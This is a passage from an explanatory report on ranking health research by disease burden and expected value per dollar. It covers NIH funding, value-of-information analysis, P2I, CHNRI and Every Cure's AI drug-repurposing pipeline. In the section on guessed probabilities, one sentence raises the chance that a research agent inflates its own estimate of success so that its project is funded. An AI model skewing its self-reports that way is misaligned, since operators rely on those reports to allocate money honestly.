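The NIH changed how it awards grants, but not in the way the committee proposed. In August 2025, a month after the report came out, the NIH (2025) announced a unified funding strategy with a sharper focus on chronic illness. FASEB's *Washington Update* lists the strategy's five principles, which cover the agency's mission, scientific merit, each institute's priorities, the distribution of grants and the money available, but not disease burden. A later summary from the NIH (2026) includes "public health needs" among the factors in funding decisions, so the NIH can consider burden but does not have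 to measure it.

Tracking NIH spending by disease may have become harder. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) gives spending for 332 categories up to 2025, but no estimates for 2026 or 2027 because of "evolving changes in the administration priorities". The missing estimates matter because experts think the disruption at NIH is deeper than its steady total suggests, according to *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (Kim, 2026).

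### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of funding to disease burden does not show whether more money would help. The NIH spends around $3.8 billion a year on Alzheimer's research, and companies spent an estimated $42.5 billion from 1995 to 2021. The two drugs that slow the disease may not slow it enough for patients and families to notice. The committee suggests that some of the money may have gone to the wrong ideas. If so, the choice of projects within Alzheimer's research mattered more than the total spent, and comparing funding across diseases would not have revealed the problem.

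A high ratio of funding to burden can also be a sign of success, as with leprosy in the previous section. From 2008 to 2019 the NIH cut HIV funding by 19%, yet its spending per DALY rose from about $6,400 to $7,300 because the burden fell faster.

Basic research is hard to assign to any disease. A discovery about how cells repair their DNA might help with a dozen cancers, and nobody can say in advance which ones. The 46 diseases in Ballreich and colleagues' study accounted for only 60% of the NIH budget. The NIH also counts some projects under several categories, so a study of breast cancer in women with diabetes could appear in the totals for both diseases.

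The funding and burden categories often don't match either. Digestive diseases look very well funded in 2019, at about $3,100 per DALY, but the NIH funding category probably includes cirrhosis and inflammatory bowel disease, whose burden Ballreich and colleagues list separately. Adding those DALYs would lower the figure to about $800. Some conditions are missing altogether, such as food allergies, which reportedly affect more than 26 million Americans but were not among the committee's 59 areas.

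One disease can also cause another. Diabetes damages the heart and kidneys, so a better diabetes treatment would prevent some of the DALYs recorded under heart and kidney disease. The National Academies point out that depression also raises the risk of other illnesses, but that shared causes such as poverty make it hard to tell how much of the extra burden is due to depression.

As with sleeping sickness, today's burden can be a poor guide to funding, especially when research takes decades to reach patients. About 6.9 million Americans have Alzheimer's disease, and the number could nearly double by 2050, which is a reason to spend more on it than its present burden would justify. The worst of the burden from antibiotic resistance may also be yet to come.

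Finally, the committee counted only American DALYs, as its task required. This makes research on HIV and tuberculosis look overfunded. Viergever's global figures in the previous section put HIV research funding at less than $14 per DALY.

### A good alarm and a bad rule

If the NIH had divided its 2019 spending on these diseases strictly by burden, each would have received about $313 per DALY. COPD funding would have risen from $112 million to about $1.6 billion, and there may not have been enough good projects or trained researchers to use the money. HIV funding would have fallen from $3 billion to $130 million, and tuberculosis funding from $488 million to about $8 million. Those cuts would have ended most of the agency's work on two of the world's deadliest infections.

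The ratio is still worth calculating because a very low figure is a reason to investigate. The committee adapted a list of questions from a 1996 World Health Organization panel: how big the problem is, why it persists, whether scientists know enough to act, how cost-effective a solution would be, and how much work is already under way. For COPD, the answers suggest that more basic research could help. For heart disease, part of the answer is that many patients don't get drugs that already work.

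The committee left out the question about cost-effectiveness because it was outside the committee's task. This is a serious gap, since the committee's stated aim was for society to invest until the cost of a little more research equals its expected benefit. The next section covers methods that try to estimate that benefit directly.

The committee also declined to name the diseases that most deserve money, partly because it lacked much of the data but mainly because any ranking depends on values. One funder may want to help the most people, another to help those with the most severe illness, and a third to help the groups with the worst health. The National Academies therefore call it "impossible to generate a single, universal list of priorities".

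Existing rankings support this. FasterCures, a health research group at the Milken Institute, scored 13 conditions on burden, healthcare costs and recent innovation. Diabetes, osteoarthritis and drug use disorders showed the largest gaps, and none is on the committee's list of conditions with low NIH funding.

But this is an argument against a single official list. The committee could have published several, showing how the order changes when severity or inequality counts for more, and which diseases stay near the top in all of them. Funders and anyone who writes a selection objective for a research agent have to choose weights anyway. Without rankings to compare, a funder can easily keep last year's budget, as Ballreich and colleagues found the NIH mostly did.

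## Ranking research by expected benefit per dollar

A low ratio of funding to burden is a reason to look at a disease more closely, but it doesn't show whether a particular study would help anyone. That depends on what doctors or patients would do differently once they had the result. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much this change would be worth. Decision theorists at Harvard developed it around 1960, and health economists later adapted it to clinical trials.

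*Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that a study is valuable to the extent that it prevents wrong treatment choices. A health system with a fixed budget has to choose treatments before anyone is sure which are best. Some of those choices turn out to be wrong, and patients lose health as a result.

### What a perfect answer is worth

The usual starting point is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the most that any study of a question could be worth:

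EVPI per patient = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

Here, d is the treatment, θ is the unknown facts, such as how well each treatment works, and E is the average over all possible values of θ. In the first term, doctors learn the facts and then choose the best treatment. In the second, they must choose the treatment that looks best on average.

*A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath, 2026) defines the net benefit (NB) for each patient as λ × e − c, where e is the health gained, c is the cost of treatment, and λ is the most the health system will pay for a unit of health.

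To get the value for a population, a funder multiplies the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) per patient by the number of patients who will face the decision. A study that would cost more than that isn't worth doing. If it would cost less, the funder still has to estimate how much of the uncertainty it would remove, because real studies leave some doubt. Economists call the value of a real study the expected value of sample information.

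Suppose 10,000 people have a disease. A new treatment has a 40% chance of being better than existing care, in which case each patient gains 0.2 QALYs. Otherwise each patient loses 0.2. The average effect is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.04, so without a study doctors should stay with existing care, for a gain of zero. After a perfect study they would use the new treatment only if it was better, for an average gain of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The study is therefore worth 0.08 QALYs per patient, or 800 in total.

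The value depends on how close the decision is:

| Chance the treatment works | Best choice without a study | Value of a perfect study (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Existing care | 200 |
| 40% | Existing care | 800 |
| 50% | Either | 1,000 |
| 70% | New treatment | 600 |
| 90% | New treatment | 200 |

The basic formula in the first section always favours a higher chance of success, but here a study of a treatment that almost certainly works is worth no more than a study of one that almost certainly doesn't. If a treatment has a 90% chance of working, doctors should already be using it, so the study is valuable only because it might show that the treatment doesn't work.

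### Two studies, before and after analysis becomes free

Suppose a funder is also considering a study of a rare disease with 200 patients. A treatment for it has a 30% chance of giving each patient 2 QALYs; otherwise, each patient loses 1 QALY.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 200 |
| Average effect without a study (QALYs) | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Value of the study per patient (QALYs) | 0.08 | 0.6 |
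| Value of the study in total (QALYs) | 800 | 120 |
| Cost of the study | $4 million | $2 million |
| Part of that cost spent on analysis | $0.5 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost per QALY | $5,000 | $16,667 |
| Cost per QALY if analysis is free | $4,375 | $1,667 |

At first, the common-disease study offers more expected benefit per dollar than the rare-disease study. If research agents make analysis free, the order reverses, because analysis was 90% of the cost of the rare-disease study and only 12.5% of the cost of the common-disease study. The rare-disease study might piece together scattered medical records, while the common-disease study spends most of its money on clinics and nurses. A priority list made before agents could do the analysis may therefore now be in the wrong order.

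The best choice also depends on the funder's budget. With $4 million, the funder could originally afford only one of the studies, but it can afford both once analysis is free, because together they would then cost $3.7 million. With $3.5 million, a funder that chose the lowest cost per QALY would pay for the rare-disease study and have too little left for the other, gaining 120 QALYs instead of 800. Cost per QALY works best for dividing a large budget among many small projects.

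The example also makes some generous assumptions:

- The study gives the right answer, and doctors follow it at once.
- Every patient with the same disease responds in the same way.
- The new treatments cost the same as existing care.
- All the patients are still waiting when the result arrives.
- A QALY counts equally whoever gains it.
- Nobody else would do the study.
- The agent's analysis is as good as a person's, and checking it costs nothing.

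Delay can matter more than the risk of a wrong answer. If each study had a 90% chance of giving the right answer, the studies would be worth 600 and 94 QALYs, and their order would still reverse when analysis became free. But if new patients arrive steadily and the result stays useful for ten years from today, a study that takes five years loses half its value.

The most doubtful assumption is that checking the agent's work costs nothing. If expert checking cost more than $325,000 for the rare-disease study and nothing for the common-disease study, the common-disease study would again offer more expected benefit per dollar.

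### Funders that tried it

Britain's National Health Service has tested the method. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) analysed four topics for one of its research programmes, including screening for macular degeneration and manual therapy for asthma. They met the programme's normal deadlines, but each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work.

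The next pilot was for NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to use. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) reexamined six of NICE's assessments. Perfect information about using clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in stroke patients was worth £865 million. For a new way of processing cervical screening samples, it was worth only £2.8 million, so further research on that question should not have been a priority. Both figures are upper limits, because a real study would be worth less than perfect information.

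In a pilot at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials with public money, Carlson, Kim and colleagues estimated the value of nine proposed trials (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018). SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) before and after seeing the estimates.

| Proposed trial | Estimated value ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
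|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast, 276 patients | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, 60 patients | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, 1,000 patients | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal, 86 patients | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal, 102 patients | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

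Eight scores changed, but none by enough to change whether a trial was approved. Seven of the eight got worse, including two for trials with a positive estimated value. No other committee rescored the proposals without the estimates, so some of the change may have come simply from reviewing them a second time. The trial with by far the highest estimated value started with the worst score, and the committee didn't change it. The committee may have had good reasons, such as doubts about feasibility, but either the estimate or the score was probably far off.

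The negative values look odd, since someone who can ignore a result shouldn't lose by having it. They arose mainly because the drugs were so expensive. Valued at $150,000 per QALY, the health that patients were expected to gain was worth less than the treatment would cost. Researchers complained that they were being penalized for prices they didn't set, so Carlson and colleagues added a second estimate that left out treatment costs.

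After the pilot, 12 committee members answered a survey about adding these estimates to the review process. Five supported it, two opposed it and five were neutral. Nine members rated the importance of various factors at the start and end of the pilot. By the end, the rating for economic value had risen by a full point on a seven-point scale, and disease burden had the lowest rating. Carlson and colleagues note that British committees had also found such estimates interesting but had not changed their decisions.

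*Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed 78 studies that set research priorities between 2000 and 2020. Only six relied on quantitative methods such as this one, while 57 used consensus methods such as surveys and workshops. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, object that consensus decisions tend to lack transparency and can give special interest groups too much influence.

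Most of those six weeks went on finding evidence, building a model and running it, tasks researchers can increasingly hand over to agents. An agent could produce a rough estimate for every proposal a funder receives. The SWOG pilot suggests that these estimates won't help much unless the funder decides beforehand how a high or low estimate should affect funding.

### What a new product costs

Value-of-information analysis suits a treatment that already exists. Someone who wants to develop a new one also needs to know how often such projects fail and how much they cost before failing. The Portfolio-to-Impact (P2I) model provides this information. *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) describes how a research programme based at the World Health Organization built the model to plan a possible fund for neglected diseases.

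P2I sorts products into 11 types. For each type it has a typical cost, length and success rate for four stages, from late preclinical work to phase 3 trials. The success rates come from records of more than 25,000 products, with adjustments from published studies and experts. If c₁ to c₄ are the costs of the stages and p₁ to p₄ the chances of passing them, then:

expected cost of starting a project = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + p₁p₂p₃c₄

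chance of a launch = p₁p₂p₃p₄

A new drug that works in a way doctors already know to be effective must pass four stages. They cost $5.0, $2.2, $5.8 and $32.8 million, and the chances of passing them are 65%, 59.7%, 38.8% and 69.1%. The expected cost is $13.6 million, because most projects fail before the expensive last stage. The chance of a launch, which here means getting through phase 3, is 10.4%, so a funder would spend about $131 million for each launch.

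The same calculation for other types gives very different results:

| Type of product | Chance of a launch | Cost per launch | DALYs it must avert to be worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug with good safety data, for a new use | 31% | $44 million | 89,000 |
| New drug, known mechanism | 10% | $131 million | 262,000 |
| New drug, new mechanism, poorly understood disease | 2.5% | $734 million | 1.5 million |
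| Vaccine that needs a new approach | 2.8% | $937 million | 1.9 million |

The last column uses P2I's value of $500 per DALY. Terry and colleagues chose this figure to compare products and don't present it as the true worth of a year of health.

An operator could use a table like this to see where cheaper research would change the ranking. If agents halved the cost of preclinical work, the third product would cost $533 million per launch instead of $734 million. The existing drug would cost the same, because it goes straight into phase 2 trials.

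P2I leaves out early research, manufacturing and the cost of getting approval, and it assigns the same odds of success to every product of a given type. Users also have to guess how much a product would reduce the disease burden. That guess is all of B in the ranking formula, so P2I itself models only p and C.

*Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases* (Bandara, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version to 754 products in development in August 2019. It estimated that developing all of them until they launched or failed would cost $21.0 billion and produce 207 launches, or about $101 million per launch. Sixteen needed products would still be missing, and developing those would cost between $5.5 billion and $14.2 billion, or $344 million to $888 million each.

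Part of this difference arises because the 754 products had already passed some of the stages. But a funder that ranked projects by cost per launch would still tend to fund the missing products last. In an earlier run of the model, on products in development in 2017, highly effective vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria were unlikely. Any one of those vaccines could be worth more than many cheaper launches.

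### $13 or $405 for every dollar

Estimates of the return on neglected-disease research vary widely. *The Impact of Global Health R&D* (2024), by Policy Cures Research (now Impact Global Health), estimates a return of $405 for every dollar, but most of that is forecast. ITEdgeNews' *Policy Cures Research release new data on the impact of global health* reports a return of $112 so far, rising to $405 by 2040.

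Christen, Audibert and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the impact of global research and development investment*, counted only what had already happened. They studied Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit that develops malaria drugs with companies and donors. It received $2.3 billion from 2000 to 2023, including money spent on failed drugs. Using sales records and trial results, they estimated that its drugs had averted 1.6 million deaths and 87 million DALYs. Their main estimate is a return of $12.99 per dollar.

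The range they give, $12.92 to $13.06, is far too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty only about the cost of buying and delivering the drugs. The value of a life matters much more. Christen and colleagues started with a US figure and reduced it for poorer countries, using a number called the income elasticity to decide by how much. The usual formula is:

value in country = US value × (country's income ÷ US income)^elasticity

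With an elasticity of 1.2, a life in a country with a fiftieth of US income counts for about 0.9% as much as an American life, and raising the elasticity to 1.5 lowers that to about 0.3%. That change alone cuts the estimated return from $12.99 to $3.84, although the drugs saved the same people.

The return also rises when they discount later years more heavily, which is strange for a project whose costs come first. Adding up their yearly figures without discounting gives a return of about $11.60. Valuing each DALY at P2I's $500 instead would give about $2.06.

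Funders can rank health research without these dollar values. The same figures show that developing and delivering the drugs cost about $243 per DALY averted, of which research was only $26. A funder could compare that with the cost per DALY of other projects without deciding how much less a poor person's life is worth. A research agent that maximises benefits in dollars could easily favour rich countries because of an elasticity its operator never checked.

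Even $243 is an average for past work, and the next malaria drug may do better or worse. Christen and colleagues give Medicines for Malaria Venture all the credit for its drugs, though partners contributed too. One author works there, and another works for the British government department that helps fund it. Still, the return stays above $1 in every version of the analysis they tried, and they left out all benefits after 2023.

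### Scoring ideas without a model

Many health questions have too little data for any of these models. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) relies on structured expert opinion instead. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* reports that a panel of 15 experts developed the method between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. One of their aims was to balance basic research against studies of how to deliver treatments.

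It has four stages:

1. Funders and policymakers define the health problem, the population, the timescale and the criteria.
2. Technical experts propose research ideas and score them separately.
3. Other people with a stake in the results decide how much weight each criterion should have.
4. The organisers calculate the scores and check how far the experts agreed.

*Prioritizing research for integrated implementation of early childhood development* used five criteria: whether research can answer the question, whether the resulting treatment or programme would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much it would reduce the burden, and its effect on equity. Experts answered a few questions under each, scoring 1 for "yes", 0 for "no", and 0.5 if they knew the subject but couldn't decide. Experts who didn't know enough left the answer blank, and blanks didn't count towards the average.

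If five experts answer "yes", two are undecided, one answers "no" and two leave a blank, the score is (5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 8 = 0.75. The overall score is the weighted average across the criteria. Here is how two invented ideas might compare:

| Criterion | Training midwives | A new vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Effective | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Deliverable | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reduces burden | 0.4 | 0.9 |
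| Improves equity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Overall, burden counts double | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Doubling one weight reverses the order. The method at least makes this visible, and it separates the experts' judgement of the facts from other people's judgement of what matters. Researchers have used it for problems such as childhood pneumonia and birth asphyxia. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* counts more than 200 published uses of the method, far more than for value-of-information analysis.

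It is also much cruder. The same source calls the final score the experts' "collective optimism" about an idea. Because every criterion runs from 0 to 1, an idea that would avert 100 times as many DALYs as another can't score 100 times as high. The five criteria also leave out the cost of the research, so the method can't rank ideas by benefit per dollar. It works best for cutting hundreds of ideas down to a few that are worth modeling properly.

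### Research with no decision to inform

Value-of-information analysis starts from a list of treatments that doctors might choose between, but basic research often matters because it adds new treatments to that list. Nobody studying odd repeats in bacterial DNA could have named the medical decision their work would improve, so the method would have assigned zero value to the research that led to CRISPR. P2I leaves out early research altogether.

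Wang and colleagues offer a partial reply with a method that puts a value on discovering why patients respond differently, even when nobody yet knows the reason. Suppose that, in the worked example, doctors already know the treatment for the common disease helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Another ordinary trial would be worthless, because it would only confirm that existing care is better on average. But a test that identified the 40% who benefit would be worth up to 800 QALYs.

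This gives only an upper limit, and it doesn't include the chance that such a test exists. It also depends heavily on how each patient would have done on the other treatment, which nobody can observe, so Wang and colleagues repeat the calculation under different assumptions. The method still can't be used to value the discovery of an entirely new treatment.

A funder can set aside part of its budget for exploratory work and choose those projects without ranking them by expected benefit per dollar. The funder would have to judge how much to set aside. This seems better than inventing a QALY figure for every project in basic biology, or refusing to estimate the value of a clinical trial because some past research, such as the work that led to CRISPR, proved unexpectedly valuable.

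### Guessed probabilities

SWOG's cancer specialists found it hard to estimate how likely a new treatment was to work. Carlson and colleagues therefore showed them past success rates and surveyed the whole committee for that type of cancer, since the team proposing a trial would probably be too hopeful. An operator should likewise avoid relying on a research agent's own estimate of its chances of success when that estimate determines whether the agent's project goes ahead.

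It also helps to check whether the guess changes the ranking. With the original costs, no probability that the treatment works would put the rare-disease study ahead of the common-disease one. The rare-disease study's value peaks at 133 QALYs, when that probability is one in three, and even then each QALY costs $15,000. Once analysis is free, the rare-disease study stays ahead as long as the probability is between about 11% and 77%, so people who disagreed about whether it was 20% or 40% could still agree on which study to fund.

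Other rankings will be more fragile, and those projects should be reported as tied. But a committee that refuses to write down a probability still assumes one when it decides that a project is promising.

### Small groups of patients

Multiplying by the number of patients puts rare diseases at a disadvantage, as SWOG's researchers pointed out. In response, Carlson and colleagues also reported the value per patient. In the worked example, the rare-disease study is worth 7.5 times as much per patient as the other study. The per-patient value is useful, but a funder that ranked studies by it alone would give two studies with equal value per patient the same priority, even if one disease had one patient and the other had a million.

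Some of the disadvantage comes from counting too few people. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* describes an Irish analysis of a treatment for childhood leukaemia that only six patients a year would need. Perfect information was worth €314,455, which wouldn't pay for much of a trial. But other countries could use the result too. Ireland has about 1% of the European Union's population, so the value across the Union might be more than €25 million if the other countries faced a similar choice. Each government has a reason to wait for another to pay, which is an argument for funding such studies jointly.

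A funder that still wants to favour small groups can give their QALYs extra weight. For the two studies to rank equally at their original costs, each rare-disease QALY would have to count as much as 3.3 common-disease QALYs. That weight is more than double the rarity bonus of 1.5 in the section on the Orphan Drug Act.

### What QALYs and DALYs leave out

Both measures reduce health to one number using weights that are open to dispute. Suppose a year with a permanent disability has a weight of 0.7. Ten more years of life for someone with that disability then count as 7 QALYs, while ten more years for someone in full health count as 10. Many people find this unfair. A funder can avoid it by counting every year of life saved in full and using the weights only for treatments that improve quality of life.

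Neither measure includes the time relatives spend on care, or the income and schooling patients lose. Christen and colleagues accept that DALYs have limitations, including their disability weights and cultural context, but used them because they make results comparable. That reason is sound for comparing two malaria drugs but weaker for comparing a malaria drug with research on dementia, because much of dementia's harm falls on the family.

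Few people want a single measure to set research priorities. *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research* surveyed 176 consumers, 137 researchers and 19 funders. In each group, 54% to 68% wanted return on investment to count alongside scientific merit, while 3% to 11% wanted it to be the only factor. Many respondents skipped the question, so the exact shares are uncertain.

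The method also works with measures of benefit other than QALYs. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) uses it to decide which ways of running trials deserve more study, and measures the benefit in extra participants. It recommends more research on a recruitment method if that could bring in at least 4.71 more people for every 1,000 in a trial. An operator whose agents work on batteries or crop diseases could also choose a suitable unit. To compare battery research with malaria research, someone would still have to decide how much the benefits of one are worth in terms of the other.

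## Every Cure: an AI system that ranks existing drugs against every disease

In the Portfolio-to-Impact table, the cheapest type of product was a repurposed drug, meaning an existing drug tested for a new use, at about $44 million per launch. Every Cure, a non-profit in Philadelphia, uses AI to score approved drugs against every known disease, then tests some of the best matches.

David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded Every Cure in 2022. As a medical student he nearly died five times from Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the organs. He studied his own blood, decided to try a kidney transplant drug called sirolimus, and has been in remission for more than 11 years.

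### Why firms leave old drugs alone

About 80% of drugs approved in the United States are off-patent, according to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). If a firm spends $20 million showing that one of them works for another disease, it may never recover the money, because doctors can then prescribe any manufacturer's cheap version, even if the firm has exclusivity under the Orphan Drug Act.

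Every Cure therefore relies on donors and the government. BioCentury's *With Every Cure, ARPA-H has found a new funding niche* (2024) reports that Every Cure sought public money because some of its target diseases may not interest philanthropists either. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded it $48.3 million in 2024 to build MATRIX, the scoring system. In February 2026 the agency agreed to pay up to $76 million more over three years. RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026) reports that the new money will fund preclinical studies of at least 20 candidates and clinical trials of ten.

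### How a pair gets its score

Every Cure describes the method in its technical documentation:

1. Engineers merge public databases into a knowledge graph. This is a network in which each point is a drug, disease, gene or protein, and each line is a known relationship, such as a drug blocking a protein.
2. Software converts each point into vectors. Some capture the meaning of the text that describes it, and others capture its position in the network.
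3. Machine-learning models study pairs in which the drug is known to treat the disease, and learn what their vectors have in common.
4. The models give every pair a "treat score".

For sirolimus and Castleman disease, one line might run from the drug to a protein it blocks, and another from that protein to the disease. A model trained on similar paths between other drugs and the diseases they treat would probably score the pair highly.

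The number of drug-disease pairs depends on which lists Every Cure uses. Its annual report gives 75 million, while its *Matrix Project* gives about 60 million. The lists in its *Public Data Releases* contain about 1,800 drugs and 22,000 diseases, which would make roughly 40 million pairs.

Every Cure updates the public scores about once a quarter and warns that they indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". A treat score is relevant to p, the chance of success in the ranking formula. It contains no information about how many people would benefit, what a trial would cost or whether someone else is already running one.

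### How people narrow the list

Every Cure has about 40 staff. By the end of 2025 they had narrowed the list this far:

| Stage | Drug-disease pairs |
|---|---|
| Possible | 75 million |
| Assessed | About 8,000 |
| Medical review | 99 |
| Deep-dive review | 16 |
| Endorsed by the Scientific Advisory Council | 11 |
| Active programmes | 9 |

Every Cure had ten active programmes by February 2026. Its medical team now assesses more than 1,000 drug-disease pairs a month, but at that rate it would need about 6,000 years to assess all 75 million. So the ranking largely determines which pairs a person looks at, although patients, doctors and researchers can also submit ideas.

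The medical team judges how likely a treatment is to work, how much it would help and whether it is feasible. Every Cure says it looks for the most impact for the money and time spent. The Scientific Advisory Council, made up of doctors, researchers and former regulators, then decides which candidates to endorse. A candidate with limited evidence is tested in the laboratory, and one with stronger evidence goes to a clinical trial, which also tests its safety in the new patients. If a treatment already works but few doctors use it, Every Cure tries to promote it to doctors, insurers and the people who write treatment guidelines.

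A partner team at the University of Pennsylvania has built separate scores for unmet need, economic feasibility and regulatory feasibility. The team's dashboard lets users choose how much weight each score gets. Penn Medicine's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project* explains that the team rejected a fixed procedure for keeping or deleting drug-disease pairs because users have different priorities.

### Scoring unmet need for $120

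Every Cure also adjusts its recommendations for how badly patients need a treatment. Sharp, Fragola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, describe how its staff had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, score 22,701 diseases from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. This took about an hour and cost about $120. Each disease's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by these weights:

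| Weight | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 1 | Five-year mortality; whether existing treatment changes the course of the disease |
| 0.75 | QALYs lost; side effects of existing treatment |
| 0.5 | Duration of the illness; how patients take the treatment |
| 0.25 | How common the disease is; how often patients take the treatment; cost; supply; regulatory barriers |

Parkinson's disease, which has several treatments, scores 18.5. Multiple system atrophy, a related disease with far fewer options, scores 23.25.

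The lowest possible total is 5.75 and the highest is 28.75. Prevalence can change the total by only one point, so a disease with 20 patients can easily outrank one with a million. Sharp and colleagues chose weights that favour rare, severe diseases without effective treatment, and they encourage other organisations to choose their own weights. The resulting score is closer to need per patient than to B, the total benefit of a successful project.

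GPT-4o's scores are also unreliable on whether existing treatment changes the course of a disease. Experts scored 40 of the diseases too, and GPT-4o ranked them similarly on mortality (a correlation of 0.85) and QALYs lost (0.82), but the correlation on treatment was only 0.04. With so few diseases, the true figure could be as high as 0.36, but that would still be poor for a criterion that has the joint-highest weight and should identify patients with no effective treatment.

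### One treatment, from score to patient

In Rosai-Dorfman disease, immune cells build up in the lymph nodes and sometimes in other organs. US doctors diagnose about 100 new cases a year, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Rosai-Dorfman disease*. Every Cure and a rare-disease programme studied the blood cancer drug lenalidomide combined with the steroid dexamethasone in patients whose disease had resisted other treatment.

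Their paper, *Lenalidomide‐Dexamethasone as an Effective and Well‐Tolerated Treatment Option*, combines clinical results with a computer analysis of the match. It reports that symptoms improved significantly with minimal side effects. Every Cure's *Press Releases* now describe the combination as a recommended preferred treatment, regardless of a patient's mutations.

This is the kind of result Every Cure wants, but the idea did not come from its ranking. Doctors in Beijing began enrolling patients in a trial of the same two drugs in June 2021, the year before Every Cure was founded. Every Cure added evidence and publicised the treatment, which could help many patients. But because doctors were already testing this match, it isn't evidence that the ranking can find matches nobody has thought of.

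The evidence for the treatment itself could be stronger too. Some cases of the disease clear up on their own, so a comparison group would be useful. A larger Chinese trial, due to finish in April 2027, is expected to enrol 40 patients and give all of them the drugs, according to Tundra Space's *Efficacy and Safety of the RD Regimen (Lenalidomide, Dexamethasone)*.

A patient with Castleman disease is a better example of the software suggesting the drug. After every available treatment had failed, Every Cure's platform identified the arthritis drug adalimumab (Humira). *When every drug becomes a possibility* presents this as one of the platform's successes, but it is a single case.

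The three recoveries in Every Cure's annual report are not evidence for the ranking. Every Cure makes clear that each time, the patient or someone close to the case contacted Fajgenbaum directly. It also doesn't report how many of its nine programmes began with a high score and how many with an expert's suggestion.

Early leads often don't become programmes. In 2024 RARE Daily listed arginine for sickle cell disease, folinic acid for autism, and bosutinib for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, as promising leads. Only folinic acid is named among the nine programmes, and for a different condition, cerebral folate deficiency. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since dropping leads is part of the reviewers' job.

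### Neglected uses and neglected diseases

Several of the nine programmes are for conditions that thousands of scientists already study, including breast cancer and major depression. One tests whether injections of lidocaine, a cheap local anaesthetic, make breast cancer less likely to return after surgery. Although many scientists study breast cancer, a firm has little reason to test lidocaine for it. An operator should therefore estimate N, the chance that nobody else would solve the problem soon, for each project rather than for each disease.

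Another programme is for Bachmann-Bupp syndrome, which doctors have identified in only about 20 people worldwide. Its drug is DFMO, also called eflornithine, a long-used treatment for sleeping sickness.

Searching across all drugs and diseases can turn up useful projects that the market ignores. It is less clear whether this search helps with diseases that scientists know little about.

A disease with little published research has few lines in the knowledge graph. A missing line may mean researchers tested a relationship and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. In Drug Target Review's *From fragments to maps*, Elaine McVey Houskeeper, who runs the company EvE Bio, says public data on how drugs act cover favoured targets and lack confirmed negative results.

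A simple formula shows how this can affect a ranking:

score = (1 + s) ÷ (10 + n)

Here n is the number of relevant findings about a pair, and s is how many of them support the match. A pair with no findings scores 10%. If 14 of 20 findings support a match for a well-studied disease, the pair scores 15 ÷ 30 = 50%. If there are only two findings about a match for a poorly studied disease and both support it, the pair scores 3 ÷ 12 = 25%.

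Both scores are reasonable estimates, but a team that has time only for pairs above 40% will never review the second pair. MATRIX's models are far more complicated, and they could also give a pair a high score because of a coincidence in thin data. Every Cure uses reviewers' judgements to retrain its ranking software, so if reviewers often reject pairs for lack of evidence, the software may rank poorly studied diseases even lower.

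The unmet-need score should move some of these diseases back up, but it has a similar weakness. GPT-4o gave every disease a number, even when it had little information. For example, when given "epilepsy-microcephaly-skeletal dysplasia syndrome", it tended to score ordinary epilepsy instead. A blank would at least have shown the reviewer that the information was missing. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned from literature that reflects existing research priorities, and suggest adding data from disease registries.

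One possible remedy is to rank drugs separately within each disease. Every Cure's *Deep dive* describes this as a distinct use of the models, with ranking the whole matrix as the main one. Reviewing the top-scoring drug for each of 22,000 diseases would take about 22 months at the current pace. Many of those reviews would end quickly for lack of evidence, but they would also identify diseases for which a small laboratory study might be worth funding.

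### Testing a model on diseases with no treatment

Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard designed an earlier model, TxGNN, for diseases with few or no treatments. When a disease has no known drug, TxGNN finds similar diseases in its knowledge graph and uses what doctors know about treating them. Bio-IT World's *AI Points to Drug Repurposing Opportunities for Diseases Without Cures* (2024) reports that TxGNN ranked nearly 8,000 drugs, including some still in trials, for more than 17,000 diseases, about 92% of which had no existing drug.

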